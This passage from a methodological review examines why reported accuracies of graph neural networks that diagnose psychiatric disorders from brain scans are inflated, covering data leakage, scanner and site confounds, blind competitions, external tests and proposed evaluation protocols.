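The rates vary so much partly because the reviewers looked for different errors. None of the counts is specific to GNN studies of resting-state fMRI, so the share of those studies affected is unknown. The EEG figure is probably too high for them, since most EEG studies cut recordings into many windows, while many GNN studies use one graph per person.

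Studies with leaks report higher accuracies. In Racz and Csukly's review, the median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with a leak and 86% for those without. Different teams, data and models could explain some of that difference. But six of the papers tried both ways of splitting windows on the same data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when each person's windows stayed together.

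Results affected by leakage also end up in pooled averages. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, checked a meta-analysis of studies that predicted whether treatment for depression would work. At least 20 of the MRI studies, or 45%, seemed to have selected features using all participants' outcomes, including those in the test set. Without the suspect studies, the pooled log diagnostic odds ratio for MRI fell from 2.53 to 2.02. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, that is a fall in accuracy from about 78% to 73%. MRI still did better than clinical data, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Leakage could also have inflated the average accuracies in Chan's review of GNNs, since the reviewers used the published figures as they were.

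Most of these counts rely on how papers describe their methods. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this misses errors that exist only in the code. When they checked studies that predicted civil wars, they found leaks in all four papers that had reported that complex models beat logistic regression. No reader could have found these leaks in the text, and the complex models' advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them.

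Two papers in areas close to psychiatric imaging were retracted. The first, described by Rosenblatt and colleagues, was a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection, but by then the paper had collected many of its 254 citations. The second reported that a neural network could recognise autism from genetic variants with 88% accuracy. *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”* (O'Sullivan, 2025) reported an error in the network's code, and the journal has published a retraction notice.

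Outsiders could find such errors because they had enough material to repeat the analysis. Chen and colleagues could seldom obtain such material for the psychiatric imaging studies they reviewed.

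## Tests on unseen sites and a blind competition

A team can keep every test participant out of training and still report a higher accuracy than the network would reach at a new hospital. A random split puts people from the same sites in both the training and test sets, so anything the network learns about the sites also helps it in the test. Only a test at a site left out of training shows whether the network has learned anything about the disorder.

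### When the scanner gives away the diagnosis

Suppose two hospitals each scan 100 people. Hospital A scans 80 patients and 20 controls, and hospital B scans 20 patients and 80 controls. A network that can only tell the two scanners apart, and labels everyone from A a patient and everyone from B a control, gets 160 of the 200 people right. Its sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy are all 80%, and its AUC is 0.80. Testing on a random split doesn't reveal the problem, because the test group comes from the same two scanners in the same proportions as the training group.

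At a third hospital, the network labels everyone a patient if the scanner resembles A's and everyone a control if it resembles B's. Its balanced accuracy is 50% in both cases, no better than chance.

Real datasets come close to this. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) lists the participants of an early version of the Japanese SRPBS dataset by site. Three sites in Hiroshima scanned 118 people with depression and 105 controls, while Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo scanned 43 people with depression and 177 controls. A rule that ignores the brain scans and calls everyone in Hiroshima depressed and everyone else a control has a balanced accuracy of 68% on these five sites. If a study also keeps the 200 controls from the four sites that scanned nobody with depression, the rule reaches 76%, which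 is above the average accuracy for depression in Chan's review.

Site differences can also hide a real signal. Suppose patients and controls differ by one standard deviation on some connection, so that the best cut-off classifies 69% of people correctly at any one hospital. Two hospitals each scan equal numbers of patients and controls, but one hospital's scanner adds two standard deviations to everyone's value. A single cut-off for the pooled data then classifies at most about 62% correctly, although patients and controls still differ by the same amount at each hospital.

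Gallo and colleagues found a hint of this when they predicted sex. Accuracy averaged 68% on the depression datasets and 73% on ABIDE, but 81% on a sample of similar size from UK Biobank, which coordinated its scanning. The people in these datasets differ too, so scanners may explain only part of the gap.

### Differences between the people

Sites also recruit different people. Yamashita and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of the machines, using the nine healthy men whom the Japanese consortium had sent around its scanners. Differences between sites in these men's scans can't come from recruitment, since the men were the same everywhere. The team fitted one model to their scans and to those of the patients and controls:

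connectivity = average + scanner + recruitment + disorder + person + noise

The scanner and recruitment effects were each at least as large as the effects of the disorders. About a third of the 35,778 connections differed significantly between sites. The recruitment differences also looked too large to be due to sampling chance, and the team concluded that each site draws on its own subpopulation. Adding more patients from the same few hospitals would therefore not make a sample representative.

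Age is an obvious example. In the same data, the people with depression averaged 42.6 years old and the controls 30.6. If ages were normally distributed, a rule based on age alone would classify about 70% of people correctly in balanced groups. A network can exploit this difference without age as an input, because connectivity changes with age.

Sex can have the same effect. *An objective quantitative diagnosis of depression* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used an SRPBS sample for its graph network. The patients and controls had similar ages, but 45% of the patients and 62% of the controls were women. Calling every man depressed and every woman healthy would have been 58% accurate. Depression is more common among women in the general population, so a network that learned to associate depression with men would be wrong more often elsewhere.

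Medication is harder to deal with because patients often take it and healthy controls don't. A network could detect the drug's effects instead of the disorder's, and prescribing habits vary between hospitals and countries. The evidence for depression is mixed. Gallo and colleagues found similar accuracies for medicated and unmedicated patients. In a German cohort described below, patients on more medication were misclassified less often, but those patients also tend to be more severely ill.

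Diagnostic practice varies as well. Gallo and colleagues point out that two people can both meet the criteria for depression while sharing only one symptom. If one hospital mostly sees people who can't sleep or eat and another mostly sees people who sleep and eat too much, a network trained at the first has learned to recognise a different group of patients from those at the second.

### What site correction can remove

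The usual remedy is ComBat. Statisticians developed it for gene expression data, and later researchers adapted it to brain anatomy and then to functional connectivity, as *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* recounts. For one connection, ComBat describes the value $y_{ij}$ of person $j$ at site $i$ as

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+X_{ij}\beta+\gamma_i+\delta_i\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $X_{ij}$ holds personal data such as age and sex, and $\beta$ describes their effects. The site shifts everyone's value by $\gamma_i$ and stretches or shrinks the remaining variation $\varepsilon_{ij}$ by a factor $\delta_i$. ComBat estimates the two site effects, using information from all the connections so that small sites don't get extreme corrections, and then removes them:

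$$y_{ij}^{\text{corrected}}=\frac{y_{ij}-\hat\alpha-X_{ij}\hat\beta-\hat\gamma_i}{\hat\delta_i}+\hat\alpha+X_{ij}\hat\beta$$

Suppose a connection averages 0.30 overall, and one site adds 0.10 and multiplies the variation by 1.25. Ignoring personal data, a measured value of 0.55 at that site becomes (0.55 − 0.30 − 0.10) / 1.25 + 0.30 = 0.42.

The difficulty is how the correction should handle diagnosis. If hospitals A and B had identical scanners and a connection were one unit higher in patients, its average would still be 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, because A has more patients. A correction that doesn't account for diagnosis would remove this gap as if it were a site effect. The average difference between all patients and all controls would then shrink from 1 to 0.64, a loss of over a third of the real signal.

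Including the diagnosis in $X$ avoids this, because ComBat can then compare patients with controls within each hospital. But a clinic doesn't yet know a new patient's diagnosis, and in a study this correction can leak the test labels. Published studies differ on whether to include the diagnosis. *TSCNet*, which describes a network for ABIDE and ADHD data, included it among the protected variables, while *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* used age, sex, education and head motion but not diagnosis.

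If A scans only patients and B only controls, no correction works. The difference between the two averages is then

$$\beta_{\text{diagnosis}}+\gamma_A-\gamma_B$$

and the data contain only this sum. A gap of 0.2 could be all disorder, all scanner, or any mixture, and every mixture fits equally well. Yamashita and colleagues ran into this with autism, since all 49 of their autistic participants came from one site. They had to leave that site's recruitment effect inside their estimate of the effect of autism.

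Scanning travelling participants allows a team to estimate the scanner effect without using any patients, then subtract that effect without removing differences in recruitment. Yamashita and colleagues reduced the scanner effect by 29% this way, and *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* applied the same correction to a depression classifier. But somebody has to travel to every scanner, which nobody did for ABIDE, and a scanner effect estimated from nine healthy young men may not apply to older or ill people.

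How much correction helps depends on the data. Gallo and colleagues report that ComBat had little influence on their depression results. They had expected this, since correction should matter less when groups are balanced and diagnosis is unrelated to site. The Japanese autism marker discussed below gained much more from correction.

### Leaving one site out

Leave-one-site-out testing, as in the audit by Ubaida and colleagues, holds back one whole site at a time for testing. Recognising scanners doesn't help a network in this test, because everyone in the test group was scanned on the same scanner, and that scanner was not in the training data.

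Each test group is only as large as its site, however, and at a site with 20 people, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about ±21 points. Gallo and colleagues found accuracies between 48% and 87% at individual sites, even though their models had trained on other people from those sites. Chance could explain much of this variation, because even if the true accuracy were 61% everywhere, the measured accuracy at a site with 30 people could easily fall anywhere from 44% to 78%.

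Reported accuracy also depends on how a team combines results from different sites. If a network is 70% accurate at a site with 170 people and 50% accurate at a site with 20, the mean of the two sites' accuracies is 60%, but the network classified about 68% of the people correctly. Papers often don't make clear which figure they report. Four of Yamashita's nine sites can't be used to measure a depression network's sensitivity or AUC because they scanned no one with depression.

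Leave-one-site-out testing is also less strict than testing on an independent dataset. ABIDE's sites all belong to one collection, and researchers have usually seen results from all of it before they design a network. In *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) make this objection and cite a finding that 93% of autism classification studies rely on ABIDE.

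### Depression models on a different dataset

Gallo and colleagues went further than leaving out one site. They trained on the whole of one depression dataset and tested on the other. Under random five-fold splits, balanced accuracy had ranged from 57% to 63%, depending on the model and dataset. On the other dataset, accuracy was lower:

| Model | Trained on PsyMRI, tested on REST-meta-MDD | Trained on REST-meta-MDD, tested on PsyMRI |
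|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 55.7% | 54.8% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 53.1% | 56.1% |

The two test sets have 2,338 and 1,039 people, so all six figures are probably better than guessing, but none would be useful in a clinic. The GCN again has no advantage over the support vector machines, even though it had some help. The team used a fifth of the test dataset to choose which version of the network to keep.

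The two collections also differ in preprocessing software, ancestry, treatment and diagnostic habits, so new sites alone don't explain the drop of roughly six points. A hospital that bought a diagnostic network from abroad would face all of these differences, so the full drop may be more relevant than the effect of new sites alone. Training on both datasets together gave about the same accuracy as training and testing within one, which suggests that a single model can cover both populations if it is trained on examples from each.

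### A depression network that held up better

Liu and colleagues report much higher figures for a network that combines brain graphs with a population graph, using resting-state fMRI, structural scans and personal data. According to the paper's discussion, its accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation was 78.85% on 457 people from SRPBS and 71.34% on 1,570 people from REST-meta-MDD. But the results section gives 78.85% as the AUC of an earlier version of the network, and the abstract gives the accuracy as 78.75%, so it's unclear what the 78.85% figure measures.

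Both of these headline accuracies come from ten folds that mixed people from all the sites, so neither measures accuracy on unseen sites. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test that they call LOSO. They define this as "leave-one-subject-out" in the introduction, but in the results they describe training and testing on "cross-site data". They almost certainly left out whole sites, because they report how much the AUC varied between test groups, and an AUC can't be calculated from one person.

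| Test | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SRPBS, ten-fold | 457 | 0.806 |
| SRPBS, unseen sites | 457 | 0.733 |
| REST-meta-MDD, ten-fold | 1,570 | 0.737 |
| REST-meta-MDD, unseen sites | 1,570 | 0.756 |
| Anding Hospital, Beijing | 373 | 0.729 |
| OpenNeuro, Russia | 42 | 0.703 |

On SRPBS, the AUC fell by seven points at unseen sites. On REST-meta-MDD it rose by two, although the paper's discussion says performance was lower at unseen sites. The rise could easily be noise, as the AUC had a standard deviation of more than nine points across the held-out sites. The AUC may have fallen only on SRPBS because site and diagnosis are more closely linked in that dataset, as the Hiroshima example suggests.

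Random splits could also explain part of a gain in accuracy reported in the same paper. Without any measures against site effects, an earlier version of the network was 69% accurate on the six SRPBS sites. With five such measures, including ComBat and a graph that links people by personal data and site, accuracy rose to almost 79%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to suppressing site effects. But a network that is given each person's site, and has trained on others from that site, can also use the proportion of patients at that site to predict a diagnosis. This would raise accuracy in a random split but not at a new hospital.

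The two outside samples are better evidence. For these, the team trained the network on SRPBS and REST-meta-MDD together. At Anding Hospital it was 70.0% accurate, with a margin of error of about five points, while the other GNNs they tried fell below 60%. In the Russian sample it classified 29 of 42 people correctly (69%, with a margin of error of 14 points). If these results hold, the network does much better on new sites than Gallo's models. However, it used structural scans and personal data as well as connectivity, and Liu and colleagues ran all the competing networks themselves. Testing a support vector machine on the same inputs would have shown how much the graphs contributed.

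### Does a cleaner sample help?

Gallo and colleagues suspect that the mixture of patients and scanners in large collections keeps accuracy down. If so, a large study with one protocol should do much better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) was such a study, with 856 patients and 945 controls from Marburg and Münster in Germany. Both sites followed the same protocol with matched scanner settings, and trained staff diagnosed everyone with the same structured interview.

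In the study's 2023 preprint, Winter and colleagues describe training 2.4 million models on structural scans, resting-state and task fMRI, and scans of the brain's wiring. They chose settings by nested cross-validation. The best balanced accuracy was 62.0%, and resting-state connectivity alone reached 61.5%, almost exactly Gallo's average for dozens of uncoordinated cohorts. Accuracy didn't improve when they left out recovered patients or analysed men and women separately. Two short questionnaires were more accurate than any scan, with 70.5% for childhood maltreatment and 70.6% for social support.

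This is strong evidence that site differences aren't the main reason for low accuracy in depression. Both sites contributed to training and testing, so the study didn't test how the models would do elsewhere. It also used only classical models, which could have missed patterns that a graph network would find, although Gallo's GCN found no such patterns in a larger sample.

Winter and colleagues also asked whether unreliable diagnoses could explain the low accuracy. Their correction divides the correlation between predicted and actual diagnosis by the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. An accuracy of 61.5% in balanced groups is a correlation of 0.23. Two clinicians who interview the same person often disagree about depression, and the team took a reliability of 0.28 from the literature. The corrected correlation is 0.23 / √0.28 = 0.43, or an accuracy of about 72%. So even against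 a perfect diagnosis, the best connectivity model would be wrong about more than a quarter of people. The correct figure for this sample is probably below 72%, since structured interviews should be more reliable than 0.28.

### The autism competition

The most trustworthy accuracy for diagnosing autism comes from a contest in which the competitors couldn't see the test data. The Imaging-Psychiatry Challenge (IMPAC) ran from May to July 2018 and offered prize money for the ten best entries. It attracted 146 participants, and 61 teams submitted entries, according to *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022).

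The organisers gave teams preprocessed data from 549 autistic people and 601 controls, all from ABIDE. They kept back data from another 398 autistic people and 569 controls, some from ABIDE and the rest from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris. Teams submitted code, which a central server trained on the public data. During the contest they saw only their cross-validated score on those data. At the end each team chose one entry, and the organisers ranked the chosen entries by AUC on the hidden set.

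A blend of the ten best entries had an AUC of 0.80, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% in balanced groups if scores are normally distributed. The AUC was 0.79 with functional scans alone and 0.66 with structural scans alone. The blend found 89% of the autistic people at a cut-off that wrongly flagged half of the controls, and 25% at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 3% of controls.

The ten winning methods were simple. All used the tangent-space measure of connectivity that came with the organisers' example program. Six relied on logistic regression and two on linear support vector machines, and most combined several atlases. The best entry reached an AUC of 0.799. The example program reached 0.790 after the organisers replaced its 39-region atlas with one of 249 regions. With a test set of this size, an AUC near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so 61 teams working for two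 months produced no clear improvement on the example program with the larger atlas.

Some competitors entered graph convolutional networks (GCNs). Traut and colleagues report that the deep learning entries did well on the public data and poorly on the hidden data. GNNs for brain scans were new in 2018, and a contest today would attract better ones. But the competitors were trying to win, so their GCNs represent the approach more fairly than a GCN run as a baseline for someone else's method.

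### What the organisers learned about overfitting

Many competitors overfitted, even though only the hidden data counted. Entries with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 scored about the same on the hidden set, but those above 0.8 didn't keep their lead. As the weeks passed, scores on the public data climbed while scores on the hidden data barely moved.

This can happen without any leak of test labels. A team that keeps whichever atlas or setting raises its cross-validated score is picking the best of many tries, and cross-validation does not protect against that. Most published GNN accuracies come from teams in the same position but with no hidden test set to check their results against.

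The organisers forgot to remove 56 people from the Paris hospital who were also in ABIDE, and found out only after awarding the prizes. They removed the duplicates for their later analyses, and the ranking of the top ten stayed roughly the same. ABIDE is public, so a competitor could in principle have downloaded the scans and diagnoses of many of the hidden participants. The overfitted entries scored poorly on the hidden data, which suggests that few competitors tried this.

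### From 0.80 to 0.72

After the contest, Traut and colleagues tested the blend on 360 autistic people and 268 controls from EU-AIMS, a European research project whose data had not been used for training. The AUC fell to 0.72, equivalent to an accuracy of about 66%, and the samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The entries ranked in roughly the same order as on the hidden set, so the hidden set was useful for comparing methods but not for predicting how well they would work on data from a new source.

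The organisers suspect that IQ explains the drop, since EU-AIMS participants had lower scores on average. The sex ratio may also matter. In the hidden set, 12% of the autistic people and 32% of the controls were female. A rule that labelled every male as autistic would have had an AUC of 0.60 there, but only 0.54 in EU-AIMS. The entries could have learned this rule, because the public data had a similar though smaller imbalance and models can predict a person's sex fairly well from scans. Adding age and sex as inputs raised the AUC by only 0.01, perhaps because they hardly matter or because the models had already inferred them from the scans.

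New scanners alone didn't seem to hurt performance. The blend did slightly better on the people from Paris than on the hidden ABIDE participants, although the Paris scanner had half the magnetic field strength of the others. But ABIDE already included 56 people from the same Paris hospital, so the scanner may not have been entirely new to the models.

Traut and colleagues conclude that MRI is a "powerful and reliable method to study ASD" and that larger samples are the best way forward. Accuracy rose steadily as they added people from more sites, and they project an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 participants. They also call the resulting markers fragile when the data change. Both statements fit the results if "reliable" means that the signal is real. The AUC fell by 0.08 on the first independent dataset, which is more than they expect to gain from a training sample almost nine times as large.

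The models stayed accurate after the organisers removed up to half of the most important brain regions. This supports one explanation for why biomarkers seldom recur across studies, which is that many connections carry overlapping information.

### The Japanese autism marker

Itahashi and colleagues trained a connectivity classifier, not a GNN, on 180 autistic adults and 550 controls in Japan. They then applied it without retraining to four other groups.

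| Group | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults used for development | 76% | 0.84 |
| New Japanese adults | 78% | 0.81 |
| ABIDE adults, United States and Belgium | 62% | 0.70 |
| ABIDE adolescents | 66% | 0.71 |
| ABIDE children | 61% | 0.66 |

The result on the new Japanese sample is the most favourable for any marker in this literature that has had a real outside test. The AUC dropped by only three points. Accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy depends on the mix of patients and controls. The marker recognised 64% of the autistic people in the new sample, down from 76% in development, but it recognised a larger share of the controls, which offset the drop.

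The AUC for adults fell by 14 points outside Japan. Diagnostic practice, scanners and ancestry all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated. A classifier trained on adults still did better than chance in children, whose brains are at a very different stage of development. A quirk of the Japanese scanners can't easily explain that result.

Without site correction, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 in the new Japanese sample and from 0.70 to 0.64 in the ABIDE adults. The lower figures are closer to how the marker would perform for the first patient at a new hospital. Head motion doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the marker did worse at sites where people moved more.

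Of the 141 connections that mattered most to the classifier, 42 differed between autistic people and controls in the same direction in all five groups. About 19 would be expected if these connections were no more consistent than the rest of the brain. These results are more consistent than those Chan and colleagues found across the published GNNs, but the direction of the difference still varied between groups for the other 99 connections.

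### Graph networks on held-out sites in 2026

In *Beyond Site Agreement*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-site-out tests of 17 models on several datasets. Most were GNNs, and many had features designed to cope with new sites. Their own model, BRIO, cuts each scan into blocks of time, reassembles random selections of them, and recalculates connectivity. It then gives more weight to patterns that stay stable when it makes the sites look alike. The table shows plain accuracies, with the spread across held-out sites.

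| Model | ABIDE, AAL atlas | ABIDE, Craddock 200 | REST-meta-MDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.1% ± 9.7 | 48.4% ± 8.6 | 56.3% ± 2.9 |
| GAT | 52.3% ± 6.0 | 54.7% ± 7.7 | 56.2% ± 6.7 |
| GIN | 52.1% ± 3.1 | 47.8% ± 10.2 | 53.5% ± 4.7 |
| Brain Network Transformer | 58.4% ± 7.1 | 54.3% ± 7.1 | 58.2% ± 5.6 |
| FC-HGNN | 49.7% ± 4.6 | 54.8% ± 5.2 | 56.8% ± 5.7 |
| CORE | 61.0% ± 5.9 | 59.7% ± 5.4 | 62.8% ± 6.0 |
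| BRIO | 62.2% ± 3.7 | 61.9% ± 3.9 | 64.4% ± 2.9 |

The standard GNNs did little better than guessing. General-purpose methods for handling new environments, which the table leaves out, didn't reliably improve on them. BRIO came first on every dataset, but its lead over CORE was only one to two and a half points, much smaller than the spread across sites.

FC-HGNN, published by Gu and colleagues in 2025, appears to be the network that Chan's review lists with 99.8% accuracy on ABIDE and 93.4% on depression. When Wang's team tested it on held-out sites, it scored about 50–55% and 57%, respectively. The participants and atlases also differed, and Wang's team had little reason to tune a rival network well, so new sites may not account for the whole drop. But the tuning would have to be very poor to bring accuracy down from 99.8% to near chance.

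Some of the models in this comparison may have been poorly tuned. In the leakage audit by Ubaida and colleagues, a graph attention network had a balanced accuracy of 59.8% on held-out ABIDE sites, seven points above the one here. A plain support vector machine in the same audit reached 63.4%, about as good as BRIO. The two studies used different samples and measures, so the comparison is only rough. Wang and colleagues didn't include a support vector machine or logistic regression, so it's unclear whether their elaborate method beats a simple one on new sites.

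They also report that BRIO reached 78.8% on SRPBS and the GCN 61.7%. The GCN's accuracy varied by 19 points from site to site. When sites differ so much in size and in their share of patients, an average of plain accuracies is hard to interpret, because a network that labels everyone a control will score high accuracy at a site where few participants are patients.

### Schizophrenia and telling disorders apart

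All the comparisons above between random splits and new sites concern autism or depression. Schizophrenia has the highest average accuracy in Chan's review, so its accuracy could drop the most at new sites. COBRE can't be used alone to test this because its data come from a single scanner. Yamashita's SRPBS sample included 48 people with schizophrenia from three sites, with 22, 14 and 12 patients. If a network's true sensitivity were 75%, the figure measured on 12 patients could be off by 25 points in either direction.

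Itahashi and colleagues trained classifiers for schizophrenia and depression alongside their autism marker, and applied each one to patients with the other disorders. The autism marker labelled 56% of people with schizophrenia and 33% of people with depression as autistic. The depression classifier labelled 83% of people with schizophrenia as depressed. A network can therefore separate patients from healthy volunteers, even at new sites, by detecting something that several disorders share. Psychiatrists often have to decide which disorder a patient has, but seldom need to tell a patient from a healthy volunteer. The accuracies in this literature almost never measure how well a network tells disorders apart.

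## Methods proposed to make evaluations more reliable

Each fault described so far has a known remedy, and most of the remedies take little extra work. But few teams apply them together, and a team that fixes one fault can still report an inflated accuracy because of another. The remedies form a six-step protocol when arranged in the order a team would carry them out.

### A protocol in six steps

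1. Before training anything, the team writes down the participants, the atlas, the preprocessing and the main measure of accuracy. It can then no longer drop awkward participants or switch atlases after seeing the results. The list may still be unrepresentative, and the atlas may be a poor choice.
2. It divides the data by person and by site. All scans, windows and copies from one person stay on the same side of the split, and so does everyone from one site. A network then gains nothing by recognising people or scanners. Duplicates with different ID numbers can still slip through, as 56 people did in the autism competition.
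3. It fits every step that learns from the data on the training part only. This includes selecting connections, scaling, site correction and oversampling. Most leaks disappear, but an input that gives away the diagnosis by itself works just as well after a clean split.
4. It gives every model, baselines included, the same number of tries at finding good settings, and chooses among them by nested cross-validation. This removes the usual advantage of the team's own network. The team still decides which settings to try, and it probably knows its own network best.
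5. It runs each tuned model on the test people once. If it looks at the result, changes the model and tests again, it is using the test people for tuning. A single test still depends on who happened to be in the test group.
6. It reports intervals, a paired test against the best baseline, and the result of every configuration it tried. Readers can then judge whether the main result was typical or lucky. They can't see a fault that all the configurations share, such as patients who moved more than controls.

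### Nested cross-validation in detail

Suppose a team has 871 people and wants to compare 20 settings of a GNN. It groups the sites into five outer folds of roughly equal size and does the following for each fold:

- Set the fold aside and divide the other four-fifths of the people into four inner folds, again by site.
- For each of the 20 settings, train on three inner folds and score on the fourth, until every inner fold has had its turn. Average the four scores.
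- Retrain the network with the best setting on all four inner folds.
- Predict the diagnoses in the outer fold, once.

This takes 20 × 4 + 1 = 81 training runs per outer fold, or 405 in all. The best inner score is somewhat too high because it is the highest of 20, but the outer scores don't have this bias because nobody used them to choose among the 20 tries.

Each of the five outer folds can have different settings, so the final accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the search for settings, rather than any single network. To get a network for actual use, the team runs the inner loop again on all participants. Mhanna and colleagues published the settings chosen in each fold, so readers can check how much they varied. Wide variation suggests either that the settings hardly matter or that the sample is too small to tell which are best.

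In nested cross-validation, researchers can easily make the mistake of splitting the outer folds by site but the inner folds at random. The inner loop then favours settings that help the network recognise scanners, and those settings are useless at the outer test sites. This mistake doesn't inflate the result, but it can make a decent model score poorly.

Giving every model the same number of tuning tries isn't perfectly fair. Twenty tries are plenty for logistic regression, which may have only one penalty to tune, but they cover few of the possible combinations for a GNN with ten settings. Equal computing time would favour the simple models even more. A team can address this by reporting accuracy after 5, 20 and 100 tries, so that readers can see whether the GNN was still improving.

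### Control checks

A team can train a simple classifier on age, sex, site and head motion alone, then test whether adding brain connectivity improves its accuracy. If it doesn't, a graph neural network's accuracy of 70% is no evidence that the network has found anything in the brain beyond these variables. This is a better test than comparing the network with the simple classifier, because a network that clearly outperforms the classifier may still owe part of its accuracy to age or head motion. The team should run the test under a random split as well as a split by site, because knowing the site can't help a model classify people from a site it wasn't trained on.

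Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, measured how easily a model could pick up the site from ABIDE connectivity. Using 534 people from six sites, he trained simple linear models to predict several attributes and corrected balanced accuracy for chance:

$$d=\frac{\text{balanced accuracy}-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, so a score of 0 means chance-level accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. The score was 0.81 for site and 0.29 for diagnosis, which correspond to balanced accuracies of about 84% across six sites and 65% across two diagnoses. These figures come from a single split, but the gap is wide. Some site information remained even after five network layers with random weights, where the site score was 0.36.

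Shuffling the diagnoses is a check on the pipeline itself. The team reassigns the labels at random, reruns everything from the selection of connections onwards, and repeats this many times. If the average accuracy is clearly above 50%, test information is probably leaking. The shuffled results also give a p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ the number that did at least as well as the real labels. With 99 shuffles and no match, $p$ is 0.01.

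The reliability of this check depends on how the team shuffles the labels. If it cuts scans into windows, all of a person's windows must get the same new label, or the check won't detect a network that memorises people. Shuffling across all sites also breaks the link between site and diagnosis, so a network that only recognises scanners will drop to 50% and the team will see no sign of a problem. Shuffling within each site preserves that link. In the earlier example, where patients made up 80% of one hospital's sample and 20% of the other's, the scanner-recognising network would still score 80% after a within-site shuffle. The team would then know that its 80% on the real labels was not evidence that the network could detect the disorder.

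Shuffling can't reveal an input that determines the diagnosis, because it also breaks the link between that input and the diagnosis. To find such inputs, the team can try to predict the diagnosis from the non-imaging inputs with a small decision tree or a simple sum, first using one input at a time and then all of them together. Near-perfect accuracy is a warning sign, as it was for the questionnaires in the audit by Ubaida and colleagues. The team should also test whether the presence or absence of each entry predicts the diagnosis, since ABIDE recorded some fields only for autistic people. An ADOS score is an unsuitable input for predicting autism even if it doesn't predict it perfectly, because clinicians used it to make many of the diagnoses.

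Finally, the team should repeat training from several random starts and report the average. The way the data are split also affects the results. Rahbar compared two pretrained models for structural scans with an untrained copy, on three targets at five depths of the network. On one split, a pretrained model led by at least 0.05 in five of the 30 comparisons. When scores were averaged over 50 splits, only one comparison showed a lead that large. The largest lead on the single split was for diagnosis, where the pretrained model scored 0.241 and the untrained copy 0.084. Averaging reduced that lead from 0.157 to 0.023.

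### GraphNetz and statistics by default

Many papers leave out intervals and statistical tests because the usual software doesn't produce them. Da Costa and Modenesi built GraphNetz to produce them automatically. A user chooses the networks, datasets and random starts, and the program trains every combination. It returns an average with a 95% interval for each network on each task, paired tests between networks, and a ranking across tasks.

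The paired tests use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The tests therefore need enough random starts to detect a difference. Comparing four networks in pairs takes six tests. With five starts, the smallest possible p-value in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is 0.0625, or 0.375 after correction, so even a network that scores higher on every start can't reach significance. With ten starts, the corrected value can fall to 0.012.

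For the ranking, GraphNetz calculates how far apart two average ranks must be to differ significantly:

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of networks, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $q$ is a constant from statistical tables, 2.57 for four networks. With ten tasks, $CD$ is 1.48 ranks. The largest gap da Costa and Modenesi found was 0.80 ranks, which would be significant only with about 35 tasks or more.

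GraphNetz comes with 63 datasets, none of them psychiatric fMRI, and its five built-in models are all GNNs, so a psychiatric team would have to supply the scans, the site-based splits and the logistic regression. It also trains with fixed settings instead of tuning each network. The interval can mislead too, because it narrows as random starts are added. If accuracy varies between starts with a standard deviation of two points, the interval is ±1.4 points with ten starts and ±0.6 with 40. With 241 test people, the margin of error from the choice of people is about ±5.5 points in both cases.

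### What one team cannot fix alone

Laboratories can compare their results more easily when researchers publish their cross-validation folds and individual predictions. For example, Mhanna and colleagues released files that let a second team run a new network on the same folds without rebuilding the first models. However, any flaw in the shared folds affects every later comparison that uses them.

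Preregistration means filing a dated plan in a public registry before the analysis. This makes it harder to present the best of many results as the only one, and outsiders can look for registered studies that were never published. With a public dataset such as ABIDE, however, nobody can verify that the team hadn't already tried its network on the data before filing. Preregistration is more convincing if the scans haven't been collected yet or somebody else holds them.

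Choices that earlier teams made using the same dataset can inflate a careful team's reported accuracy, even if no individual team leaked test data. Suppose 100 networks guess at random on the same 871 people. About half will score above 50%, and those will average 51.4%. If a later team keeps only those networks and takes their majority vote, the vote will be right about 58% of the time on these 871 people, far outside the usual margin of error, but only 50% of the time on anyone else.

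Real teams pass on less information than this because they copy an atlas or a design rather than a set of predictions, so the inflation should be smaller. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how many failed attempts went unpublished. But a network designed in 2026 reflects years of papers about what works on ABIDE, so even a perfect nested cross-validation on ABIDE no longer tests it on fresh data.

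Hidden test sets help make evaluations more reliable, as the autism competition showed. But they also become less reliable if the organisers return a score after every submission, because competitors can then tune their models to those scores. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, reveal the scores only at the end, and eventually replace the test set with scans of people from new hospitals.

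### Has a pretrained model already seen the test people?

The public datasets commonly used for testing are also the easiest to collect for pretraining. A large pretrained model may therefore have been trained on the test participants' scans before researchers split the data.

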